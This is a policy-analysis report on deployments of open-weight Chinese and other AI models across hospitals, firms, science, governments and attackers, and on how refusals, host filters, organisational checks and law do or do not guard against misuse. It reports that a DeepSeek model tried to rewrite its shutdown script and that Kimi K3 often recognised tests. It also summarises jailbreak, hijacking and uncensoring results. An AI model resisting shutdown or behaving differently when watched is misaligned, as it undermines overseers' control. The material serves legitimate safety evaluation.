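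AI rules vary widely across Asia. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires checks on high-risk systems. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI but doesn't require any review, and India and Singapore have relied on guidelines.

Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had no general AI law at the start of 2026. But Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 both require an organisation to assess the impact before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. A hospital that feeds patient records to a self-hosted model could easily fall under that rule. South Africa's data law restricts important decisions made entirely by computer. People who say these countries have no AI rules tend to overlook these laws, though how often regulators enforce them is a separate question.

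### Laws and users side by side

The table combines these laws with Microsoft's figures for the end of 2025 and the ten countries with the most reachable Ollama servers.

| Country | Working-age people using AI | Top ten for reachable servers | Legal review of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | No | Guidelines only |
| Singapore | 60.9% | Yes | Guidelines only |
| France | 44.0% | Yes | EU rules: powerful models now, high-risk uses later |
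| South Korea | 30.7% | Yes | High-impact uses |
| Germany | 28.6% | Yes | EU rules, as in France |
| United States | 28.3% | Yes | Some states, mainly for large developers |
| Vietnam | 23.5% | No | High-risk uses |
| South Africa | 21.1% | No | Limits on automated decisions |
| Japan | 19.1% | No | None compulsory |
| China | 16.3% | Yes | Services offered to the public |
| India | 15.7% | Yes | Guidelines only |
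| Nigeria | 9.3% (regional average) | No | Impact assessment under data law |
| Belarus | 8.4% | No | No general requirement apparent |
| Kenya | 8.1% | No | Impact assessment under data law |
| Russia | 8.0% | Yes | No general requirement apparent |
| Cuba | 6.1% | No | No general requirement apparent |

The two countries with the highest rates of AI use, the Emirates and Singapore, are rich and rely on guidelines, so unreviewed use is not only a problem of poor countries with weak governments. India probably has the most users of any country without a general review law. Its working-age population is about the size of China's, and 15.7% of it, or roughly 150 million people, use AI. Many of them presumably use ChatGPT or Gemini, which have their developers' safeguards whatever Indian law requires.

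By comparison, DeepSeek has few users in Russia, Belarus and Cuba. If Russia has about 95 million people of working age, 3.4% of them is a little over 3 million, about a fortieth of the Chinese figure. But Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI grew by 25% in Russia and 28% in Belarus between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, putting both among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest. The estimate doesn't show how much of that growth came from DeepSeek.

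A country's law shows which companies and public bodies have to review their AI, but very little about what individuals run on their own machines. Five of the ten countries with the most reachable servers (India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom) had no general review law at the start of 2026. China has the most servers and one of the world's strictest systems, but its rules on generative AI don't cover a private server with no public users. The EU's rules on users don't cover the German hobbyist with an altered model either.

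## Locating use by sector

A national average doesn't show who is using AI or for what. A chatbot that helps a guest rebook a flat and one that suggests a cancer drug both count as AI use, but an inspector would worry far more about the second. No public dataset sorts open-weight use by sector, so the evidence comes from documented cases, most of which are known only because somebody had a reason to publicise them.

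The table compares five groups of users on the same questions.

| Users | Model | Why they chose it | Route | Who reviewed it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospitals | DeepSeek, usually R1 where known | Cost, privacy, reputation | Mostly the hospital's own systems | The hospital, if anyone | Many installations, patchy use |
| Three US companies | Qwen, Kimi and others | Price, speed, ease of adapting | US servers, at least for Airbnb | The company | Heavy daily use, some dependence |
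| Scientists | Qwen most often, then Llama | Unknown | Not recorded | No routine review of model choice | Fast growth, strongest in China |
| Chinese local governments | DeepSeek-R1 | Official enthusiasm | Government cloud or ready-made machines | The department | Few repeat purchases |
| Criminals and armed forces | DeepSeek in the best-known cases | Unknown | Often unknown | Nobody outside | Bank breaches, military tenders |

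### Hospitals that installed DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 10 February a hospital attached to Sun Yat-sen University announced that it was using DeepSeek, and 32 more of China's top 100 hospitals followed within a month. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, traced the hospitals' dates by searching their websites and WeChat accounts. By late June they had found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

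National counts rose just as fast. At least 300 hospitals had started using DeepSeek by early March, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). By early May the count was more than 820, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). That is only about 2% of China's roughly 38,000 hospitals, but it includes many of the biggest.

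Jiang and colleagues found 58 hospital deployments, of which 37 ran on private systems. The hospitals didn't disclose how they ran the other 21. Hospitals named a version for 26 of the deployments, and it was always R1. Even these hospitals may not be running the full model, because DeepSeek also published several much smaller models under the R1 name, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Some of them run on a single graphics card and are far less capable.

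Hospitals had practical reasons to choose DeepSeek. Chang, Xu and Wei, neurosurgeons at a leading Beijing hospital, argue in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* (2025) that it eases what they see as the main obstacles to using AI in medicine: privacy, cost and the difficulty of interpreting a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues add that social media coverage put pressure on hospitals to adopt DeepSeek quickly so that they wouldn't look backward.

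The hospitals mostly reviewed the model themselves. For 21 of the 58 deployments, they said they had assessed DeepSeek before using it, but they gave results for 13 and explained the method for none. The reported accuracy in diagnosis, 90% to 100%, looks high compared with the 62% to 89% found in academic studies that checked DeepSeek against known answers. The tasks differed, so some of the gap may be real, but nobody can check without the hospitals' methods. Some hospitals may also have run tests that they never mentioned.

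Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using patient records from ten Chinese hospitals. R1 reached the right diagnosis from the admission notes in 30 of 47 cases (64%), tying with the best of the OpenAI models they tried. It was much better at extracting facts from discharge summaries, with 97.7% correct. They used DeepSeek's own online service in early 2025, so the test doesn't cover any hospital's installation. Newer models would probably score higher, but a hospital that installed R1 and never updated it would still have the older model. The results suggest that R1 was good enough for paperwork but needed a doctor's check on diagnosis, and hospitals intended 60% of the deployments to help with diagnosis.

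Deployment at a hospital does not show how many of its doctors use the system. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. About 43% said that their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but only 112 respondents (about 20%) had used it to write medical records. Even if all 112 worked at institutions with DeepSeek, they would be fewer than half of the respondents there. The true share is probably lower, although some respondents may have used DeepSeek for diagnosis and not for records.

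Doctors' use of AI in general grew much faster than that. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, surveyed critical-care doctors at large Chinese hospitals before and after R1. The share using generative AI rose from 64.7% in December 2024 to 94.1% a year later, while the share with any formal training stayed at about 13%. Only a third of the users relied mainly on DeepSeek and related models, and most of the rest preferred other Chinese models. When asked what had most increased their use, half chose better Chinese models, 31% chose easier access, which included lower cost, and only 2 of 350 chose hospital policy or infrastructure.

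Many of these doctors had therefore probably picked their own tools, whatever their hospital had announced. Both surveys recruited volunteers through WeChat and similar channels, which tends to attract people interested in AI, so Zhou's 94.1% is probably too high for critical-care doctors as a whole.

The evidence of harm is thin. An article in the medical journal *JAMA* in spring 2025 warned of "substantial clinical risk" from plausible but false answers. Later that year, the legal analysis *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* reported no known medical liability dispute over DeepSeek. A patient would have to know that the doctor had used AI before suing over it, so the absence of lawsuits is only weak reassurance.

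### Three American companies

In April 2026 two US House committees began asking American companies about their use of Chinese models. They started with the home-rental company Airbnb and with Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Their November report (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026) is based on company documents, briefings and internal evaluation records, which outsiders rarely see. The Republican chairmen who published it want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive American systems, so its facts about the companies are more useful than its warnings.

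Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees quoted this in their first letter to the company.

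If each of the 330,000 daily jobs took 2,000 tokens, Airbnb would use roughly 20 billion tokens a month. Renting servers to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost the same as paying Moonshot's launch price at 8.8 billion tokens a month, less than half that volume. For the few organisations with that much work for a model, self-hosting can pay for itself even if privacy is not a concern.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Some of the 25 could be quite small projects, because $5,000 rents one H200 chip for about ten weeks at the assumed rate of $3 an hour. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

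Anysphere's case is different because its customers didn't know which model they were using. The company built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere had advertised Composer 2 as comparable to the top American models at a fraction of the cost. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. Composer 2 may not have this flaw, but customers who don't know its base model have no reason to test for it.

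Each company reviewed its own use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the first 20 or so pages of the committees' report contain no allegation that any of the three broke the law. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures from Alibaba or DeepSeek would not include them.

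The committees cite these companies, along with Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading repository, to support their finding that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy. That share matches the Hugging Face figure, which covers downloads worldwide and doesn't measure how many American companies use the models. The committees fairly describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

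### Scientific papers

Science has the best count of actual use, because researchers normally name their tools when they publish. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. A name alone doesn't show that anyone used the model. "Solar" usually refers to sunlight and not to the language model of that name, and many papers mention GPT only as background. Dunivin therefore trained software to do three further checks:

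1. Does the word refer to a language model?
2. Did the researchers use the model in their study, or only mention it? The software agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time.
3. Is the passage just a disclosure that the authors used AI to polish their writing or search the literature? If so, it doesn't count.

That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin then separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. A researcher who uses a single family has picked it over the alternatives, but a paper that compares eight models will include open ones for completeness, so their inclusion reveals little about what researchers prefer.

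In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the 16,125 single-family papers used an open-weight model. Of these, 61% used a Chinese model, and 83% of the papers using Chinese models used Qwen. Qwen therefore accounted for half of the papers using open-weight models and 22% of all single-family papers. GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, and the share of Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

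The growth is concentrated among researchers in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. A general preference for openness among Chinese researchers should have raised their use of models such as Llama as well. Dunivin can't separate the effects of price, performance, language and access, but access may matter a lot because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

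Chinese models are also spreading outside China. Among papers with no visible link to the country, the estimated share using Chinese open-weight models rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026.

Missing data weaken the country comparison. Dunivin could find the country of the first or last author for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The open-weight share in 2026 was 35.8% among papers with a known country, well below the 44.0% for all single-family papers, so the papers without a known country differ from the rest. The 44.0% is the better estimate of how common open-weight models are in science, and the gap between China and elsewhere is less certain.

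The study doesn't record how researchers accessed the models. A researcher who "used Qwen" may have run it on a university machine or sent requests to Alibaba, and the study counts the paper the same way in either case. University ethics boards review research on people and private records, but they don't normally approve the choice of model.

### Government offices

China's local governments adopted DeepSeek as quickly as its hospitals did. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, installed R1 on its own systems in early February 2025 for more than 20,000 civil servants, according to China Daily (2025). Shenzhen then put the full version on its government cloud on 10 February, according to Shenzhen Government Online. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 local governments that had deployed DeepSeek by March. Thome also found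 that governments were still using it only for customer and business services.

Many of these offices, along with state-owned companies and hospitals, bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises a Chinese journalist's interviews with the people who sold them. Only one leading vendor had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. Sales enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten after April 2025. Vendors and customers often announced a deployment before adapting the machine to the work, and some early buyers mainly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

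Vendors' complaints don't measure use, since an office that is happy with its machine may not need another. Governments that put the model on a shared cloud, as Shenzhen did, wouldn't appear in these sales. Still, repeat purchases are harder to fake than announcements, so the interviews are a good reason to give the count of 72 less weight.

The departments themselves decide how to check the model. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), an English translation of the national guidelines on government use, calls them a "basic reference" for departments, which sounds more like advice than a requirement to get approval. The US federal government, by contrast, has restricted DeepSeek in civilian procurement, so an analyst would expect less official use there and more unannounced use.

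### Criminals and armed forces

Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The name of the model doesn't show whether the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, another host or a private copy, so an analyst can't assume the case was use without safeguards. The marginal risk depends on whether the same person could have done as much damage with older tools.

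Published incidents also undercount criminal use of self-hosted models. Companies that run closed models can search their own logs for abuse and publish what they find, but misuse of a downloaded model comes to light only when investigators recover the attacker's tools or the attacker makes a mistake. Analysts can't tell how many incidents are missing.

The evidence of military use comes mostly from procurement documents. IANS reports that the committees found a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The tender shows what the army wanted to buy, but the facility may not be running yet. No developer or host could monitor a model on a disconnected network. However, a large state could also train its own model, so open weights probably save it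 money more than they give it a new ability.

### What strict sector rules do to a self-hosted model

Medicine and finance had strict rules long before chatbots. Those rules still apply when a hospital or bank runs a model itself, but many of them rely on an outside supplier, which self-hosting removes.

| Rule | With an outside AI supplier | With a self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Health privacy law, such as HIPAA in the US | The hospital needs a contract with the supplier before sharing records | No contract needed, but the hospital must still protect the records |
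| Medical-device approval | The company selling a diagnostic tool applies for approval | There may be no seller, and countries differ on tools that hospitals build themselves |
| The EU's digital resilience rules for finance | The bank must vet the supplier and put certain terms in the contract | The bank must secure and test the system itself, and report serious incidents |
| Professional liability | The doctor answers for the treatment | The same |

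Privacy rules can lead organisations to self-host. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* presents offline use as a way to meet American and European privacy requirements, and Yang and colleagues call the inability to keep medical data on site a core barrier to using closed models such as GPT. A hospital that self-hosts to comply with privacy law may therefore give up the developer's monitoring.

It may not lose much by doing so. A developer's filters target things like weapons and sexual content, and would rarely catch a wrong drug dose. A hospital needs somebody to test the model on its own patients and keep testing it, but the Chinese rules do little to require that. Jiang and colleagues found that the rules mainly bind the companies that provide AI and put few direct duties on the hospitals that use it. Wong Tien Yin, who co-wrote the *JAMA* article, told The Wire China that the chain of training,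 testing and surveying a medical model "has not been clearly defined".

Customer support, food delivery and software have no comparable sector rules. Airbnb has to follow general privacy and consumer law, but no American regulator had to approve its use of Qwen before the assistant went live. The lack of review matters less here because a bad answer about a booking is usually easy to correct. The risk from coding tools is harder to judge, because other companies may build the output into products for banks and hospitals. A bank with strict rules for its own models can still run code that an unreviewed model wrote for one of its suppliers.

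### How cases mislead

The House committees knew where to look because Airbnb's chief executive had already praised Qwen in public and an outside developer had already exposed Composer 2. A company that used the same models quietly would have been much less likely to get a letter, so the companies in the report weren't a random sample.

Companies usually keep successful use private. Airbnb, for example, disclosed how many support calls Qwen summarises only because Congress asked. Failures reach the press more easily, especially when banks are involved. Hospitals and local governments, by contrast, have an incentive to publicise their launches with favourable figures, but they don't announce it when staff stop using the system. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), for example, credits DeepSeek with a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up.

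These pressures don't cancel out. They inflate the apparent use in sectors that gain prestige from AI and hide it in sectors that gain only a lower bill. It helps to sort the evidence by what it can establish:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Someone installed the model, or plans to | More than 820 Chinese hospitals |
| Purchase or tender | Someone wanted it enough to pay | Ready-made DeepSeek machines |
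| Repeat purchase | The buyer probably found a use for it | One research institute |
| Volume of use | How much work the model does | Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day |
| Measured result | Whether the use helped or harmed | Rare; the test by Yang and colleagues used past records, not live care |

A single case can't establish how common a use is, but it can reveal gaps in the other data. Airbnb processes 20 billion tokens a month on its own copies of Qwen, so this use would appear as only a handful of downloads on Hugging Face and probably not at all on OpenRouter. Microsoft's logs would record Airbnb's guests as visiting Airbnb, not an AI service. The public measures would therefore miss one of the largest documented uses of a Chinese open-weight model in the United States. To find similar cases, an official would have to do as the committees did and ask companies directly, preferably starting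 with a random sample.

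## Checking which safeguards are missing

An analyst who knows where people run open-weight models still has to find out which safeguards are missing there. Safeguards can come from the model's training, the host, the organisation using it and the law. Each can fail separately, so the analyst has to check them one at a time. Outsiders can test the training directly and probe a host's filters, but they mostly have to rely on documents to check monitoring, workplace checks and the law.

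### What the model refuses

A refusal test sends a model requests it should refuse and counts how many it answers. The result depends heavily on how the tester words the requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) started with 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals.

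The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In each task, the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack over as many as 300 messages, and the prompts don't mention a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Security teams do the same work to learn how urgently a flaw needs fixing, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse. Whether the request is misuse depends on who is making it, and a host or employer is better placed than the model to identify that person.

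In tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The two hacking results are consistent if SaferAI's tasks, like ExploitBench's, didn't state a harmful purpose. But "refuses nothing" is too strong a summary of GLM-5.2, which seems to refuse some biology questions. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though more often and in more detail than the American ones.

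Safeguards that refuse too much are also a problem. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that grades biology requests from harmless to catastrophic, was designed partly because broad filters can block legitimate scientists and most earlier tests don't separate the grades. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when a commercial model refused to help it fight off an attacker and it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

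A model can score low on a dangerous task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model against 12 open ones, separates the two by using a second model to mark which answers are refusals. For one biology test, it also gives accuracy with refusals left out. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 30%, but its score on the questions it tried is 75%. For an open-weight model, the 75% is the more useful warning because users can remove the refusals. It may overstate the model's skill, though, if the model mostly refused the harder questions.

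### Comparing like with like

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no extra filters, as a self-hoster would. For the safeguard tests, it ran the American models with their companies' filters on, as customers get them. This comparison is sensible for judging where misuse is easiest, but it can't show which company did a better job of training its model to refuse.

By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American companies' extra filters in their joint test of Kimi K3, to measure the models' full capabilities. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a full attack on each of 41 flaws, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed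 it in six and seven. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. Kimi K3 is probably both weaker than the American models and less safe. But ordinary customers can't get the 76.2% performance, because the public versions have the filters on. A criminal might therefore get further with Kimi K3 than with a stronger model that declines the job, though the test didn't measure that.

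The institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. So Kimi K3 was presumably running on a server that Moonshot or a partner controlled, and any filters there didn't block the work either. Unlike the GLM-5.2 test, this one may be evidence about both the model's own safeguards and the server's filters.

Other tests of open models had similar results. AISI calls its testing of recent open models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a short hacking task, usually one that involved working out how a compiled program works, but the refusals didn't persist over a few more attempts.

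Z.ai did more to protect its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their result again compares a lightly protected model with a heavily protected service. Still, it agrees with what the government institutes found on earlier Chinese models.

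### Models that no longer refuse

Anyone with the weights can undo refusal training. CAISI tested only unaltered models, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily the models can be misused.

The best count of altered models comes from Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched Hugging Face for models that somebody had deliberately changed to stop them refusing, and published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Their software sorted 17,727 candidates and discarded 30% as false hits. That left:

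| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Blends with other models | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The 3,471 figure is the better estimate of how many distinct altered models exist, though it counts entries on the site and may include duplicates. New originals appeared at about 89 a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after that. Part of the rise came from a new tool that made altering models much easier, so demand did not necessarily quadruple.

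About 38% of the entries descend from Chinese models, and 80% of those from Qwen, which gives roughly 3,750 altered Qwen entries. Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives that spring, so people had deliberately removed the refusals from about 3% of them. The two counts probably use different definitions, but most people who modify Qwen clearly do so for other reasons.

Garcia and colleagues didn't have a person check the software's sorting or measure its error rate. They also left out other sites, such as ModelScope, and models that people keep private. An altered model may still refuse some unsafe requests. Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study of 8,608 "uncensored" models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

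A different method gave a broadly similar total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or 1.7%, and the site had flagged only 16.5% of them. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. The most downloaded, with 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified base model that its developer hadn't trained to refuse. The download total is therefore a poor measure of how many people went looking for a model without safeguards.

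Most altered models are well below the frontier. The most common size, at 41% of entries, was 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or gaming computer. Altered models of that size are a concern for harassment or scams, but much less so for the long network attacks that AISI tests.

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 programs built on these models on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They classed 411 (25%) as malicious by design, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Publishing a program doesn't show that anyone used it, so these figures measure interest more than harm.

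### What a host adds

An analyst can measure a host's filters by sending the same requests to the host and to a private copy of the same weights. Any extra refusals from the hosted version come from the host. Many published tests don't separate the host's refusals from the model's. Anzen Research, a group that publishes safety audits, warns that some of its refusal figures for Kimi K3 reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 itself, and cautions that tests through Z.ai's service or other hosts could give different results.

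The size of the effect varies. In the Concordia AI test, provider filters blocked most of a DeepSeek model's attempts to rewrite its shutdown script. AISI also ran its open models through providers other than their developers, but met few obstacles. It may have had an arrangement with those providers that ordinary customers wouldn't get, so its experience is only weak evidence of how they treat the public.

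Anzen Research also found that Kimi K3 almost always showed signs of recognising a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, every refusal score in this section is somewhat too high.

Monitoring is harder to check than filtering, because a tester can see when an answer is blocked but not whether anyone reads the logs. An analyst would want figures on how many accounts a host has closed and why, or at least a confirmed case of a host acting on misuse it detected. Terms of use alone, like DeepSeek's, are weak evidence of monitoring.

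Licences can also make a model seem safer than it is. Longpre and colleagues found that Hugging Face downloads are shifting from models whose licences allow any use to models whose licences include acceptable-use policies. Such a policy gives the developer grounds to sue, but for this layer it counts as a written rule without monitoring.

Some hosts may not be trying to prevent misuse. Garcia and colleagues describe a commercial service that offers 144 models, including mainstream closed ones, and also sells access to models advertised as uncensored. Its customers appear in the data as users of a third-party host, which an analyst who didn't know what the service sells might take as a sign of supervision.

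### What the organisation checks

The deploying organisation usually knows most about how its staff use a model, and outsiders know least, but organisations disclose little. For most of the deployments in Jiang and colleagues' study of Chinese hospitals, the hospital didn't say whether it had assessed DeepSeek first. An analyst should record those deployments as unknown instead of assuming that they were or weren't checked.

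An auditor with access could learn more by asking a few questions. Did the organisation test the model on its own cases before using it and after each update? Which systems and records can the model reach? Who has to approve its output, and does that person have time to read it?

The question about access matters most for agents, because they act on other systems. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, and it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Withholding the password to a payroll system is therefore a much stronger safeguard than instructing the model not to touch it.

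GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, a related risk in which an attacker hides commands in an email or document that an agent reads. CAISI found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When the testers used software to search for new attacks, it resisted them longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the American closed ones.

Organisations can also add their own filters. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital that runs its model offline, screens and logs every request, and requires a doctor to sign each diagnosis is better protected against a wrong diagnosis than one whose doctors paste notes into a public chatbot.

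### Rules on content and rules on capability

A country can regulate AI strictly and still have no rule about the harm an analyst is worried about. In China, for example, the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, Stanford China specialist Graham Webster told reporters, according to The Next Web.

A chatbot can have safeguards against discussing banned political subjects but none against helping with hacking. If an official asks it a thousand questions about those subjects and it answers none, the official still doesn't know whether it would help someone hack into a bank. GLM-5.2 comes from a country with strict content rules, yet it attempted every exploit task that CAISI set.

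Chinese researchers do test for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. These are the laboratory's own tests, though, and a company can release a model without them. That may change, as policy analysts said in July that tighter regulation could be close (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). DeepSeek's December policy is a company rule, but it moves in the same direction by requiring separate approval to release weights.

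The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. This is the closest thing to a rule on capability, but it doesn't cover people who download the weights later. In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

Government testing can fill some of this gap if the results come out in time. In Just Security, an online law and policy journal, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results weren't published for months. The Kimi K3 assessment was finished a week after the model's launch. Moonshot published the weights four days later, so the test gave defenders a warning but didn't work as a legal safeguard.

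### Closed models fail too

The fair comparison for an open-weight model is the closed model a person would otherwise use, and some closed models have weak safeguards. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford set of five tests on which a higher score means a safer model. One of the tests, HarmBench, measures how well a model resists harmful requests.

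| Model | Weights | HarmBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The averages hide most of the differences between the models, because the five tests also cover things like social bias and whether a model refuses harmless requests, on which all six do well. On HarmBench, the developer mattered more than whether the weights were open. Grok-4 did worse than R1, and Gemini was level with Llama.

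Newer closed models are still vulnerable. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can patch a weakness for every user at once, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. So closed models have a bigger advantage over months than a test on a single day suggests, provided that their developers make the repairs.

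### Scoring a use

"Without safeguards" can mean that one of the four layers is missing or that all of them are. To make the claim checkable, the analyst first names a harm and then scores each layer against it on a simple scale. Naming the harm matters because a safeguard against one harm may do nothing about another.

| Layer | 0: missing | 1: weak or unproven | 2: works in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
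| Model | Altered, or does the harmful task without resistance | Avoids the harm some of the time, or only the developer has tested it | Avoids it reliably in outside tests |
| Host | No outside host, or one that permits the harm | Terms forbid it, but there is little evidence of enforcement | Outside tests or published figures show filters or bans working |
| Organisation | No organisation involved, or no checks | The organisation says it checks | An outsider has seen the results |
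| Law | No rule covers the harm, or nobody is placed to notice a breach | A rule applies, with little evidence of enforcement for AI | A regulator checks for this harm |

A question mark means there is no evidence either way. The scores below are rough judgements from the evidence so far, and another analyst could reasonably score some of them a point higher or lower.

| Use | Harm | Model | Host | Organisation | Law | Layers missing |
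|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private user, Claude in Anthropic's app | Help with hacking | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Private user, Grok in xAI's app | Help with hacking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Private user, DeepSeek's app | Help with hacking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Private user, Kimi K3 on a host with terms but no filters | Help with hacking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Airbnb, its own version of Qwen | Wrong answer to a guest | ? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
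| Chinese hospital, R1 on its own system | Wrong diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private user, unaltered small model at home | Help with hacking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Private user, altered small model at home | Help with hacking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Outside tests of Claude and Grok usually cover the training and the company's filters together, so those rows give both layers the same score. Hacking is a crime for both groups of users, but the law scores 1 for the app users because the company has account records that police could request, and 0 for the home users because they leave no such records.

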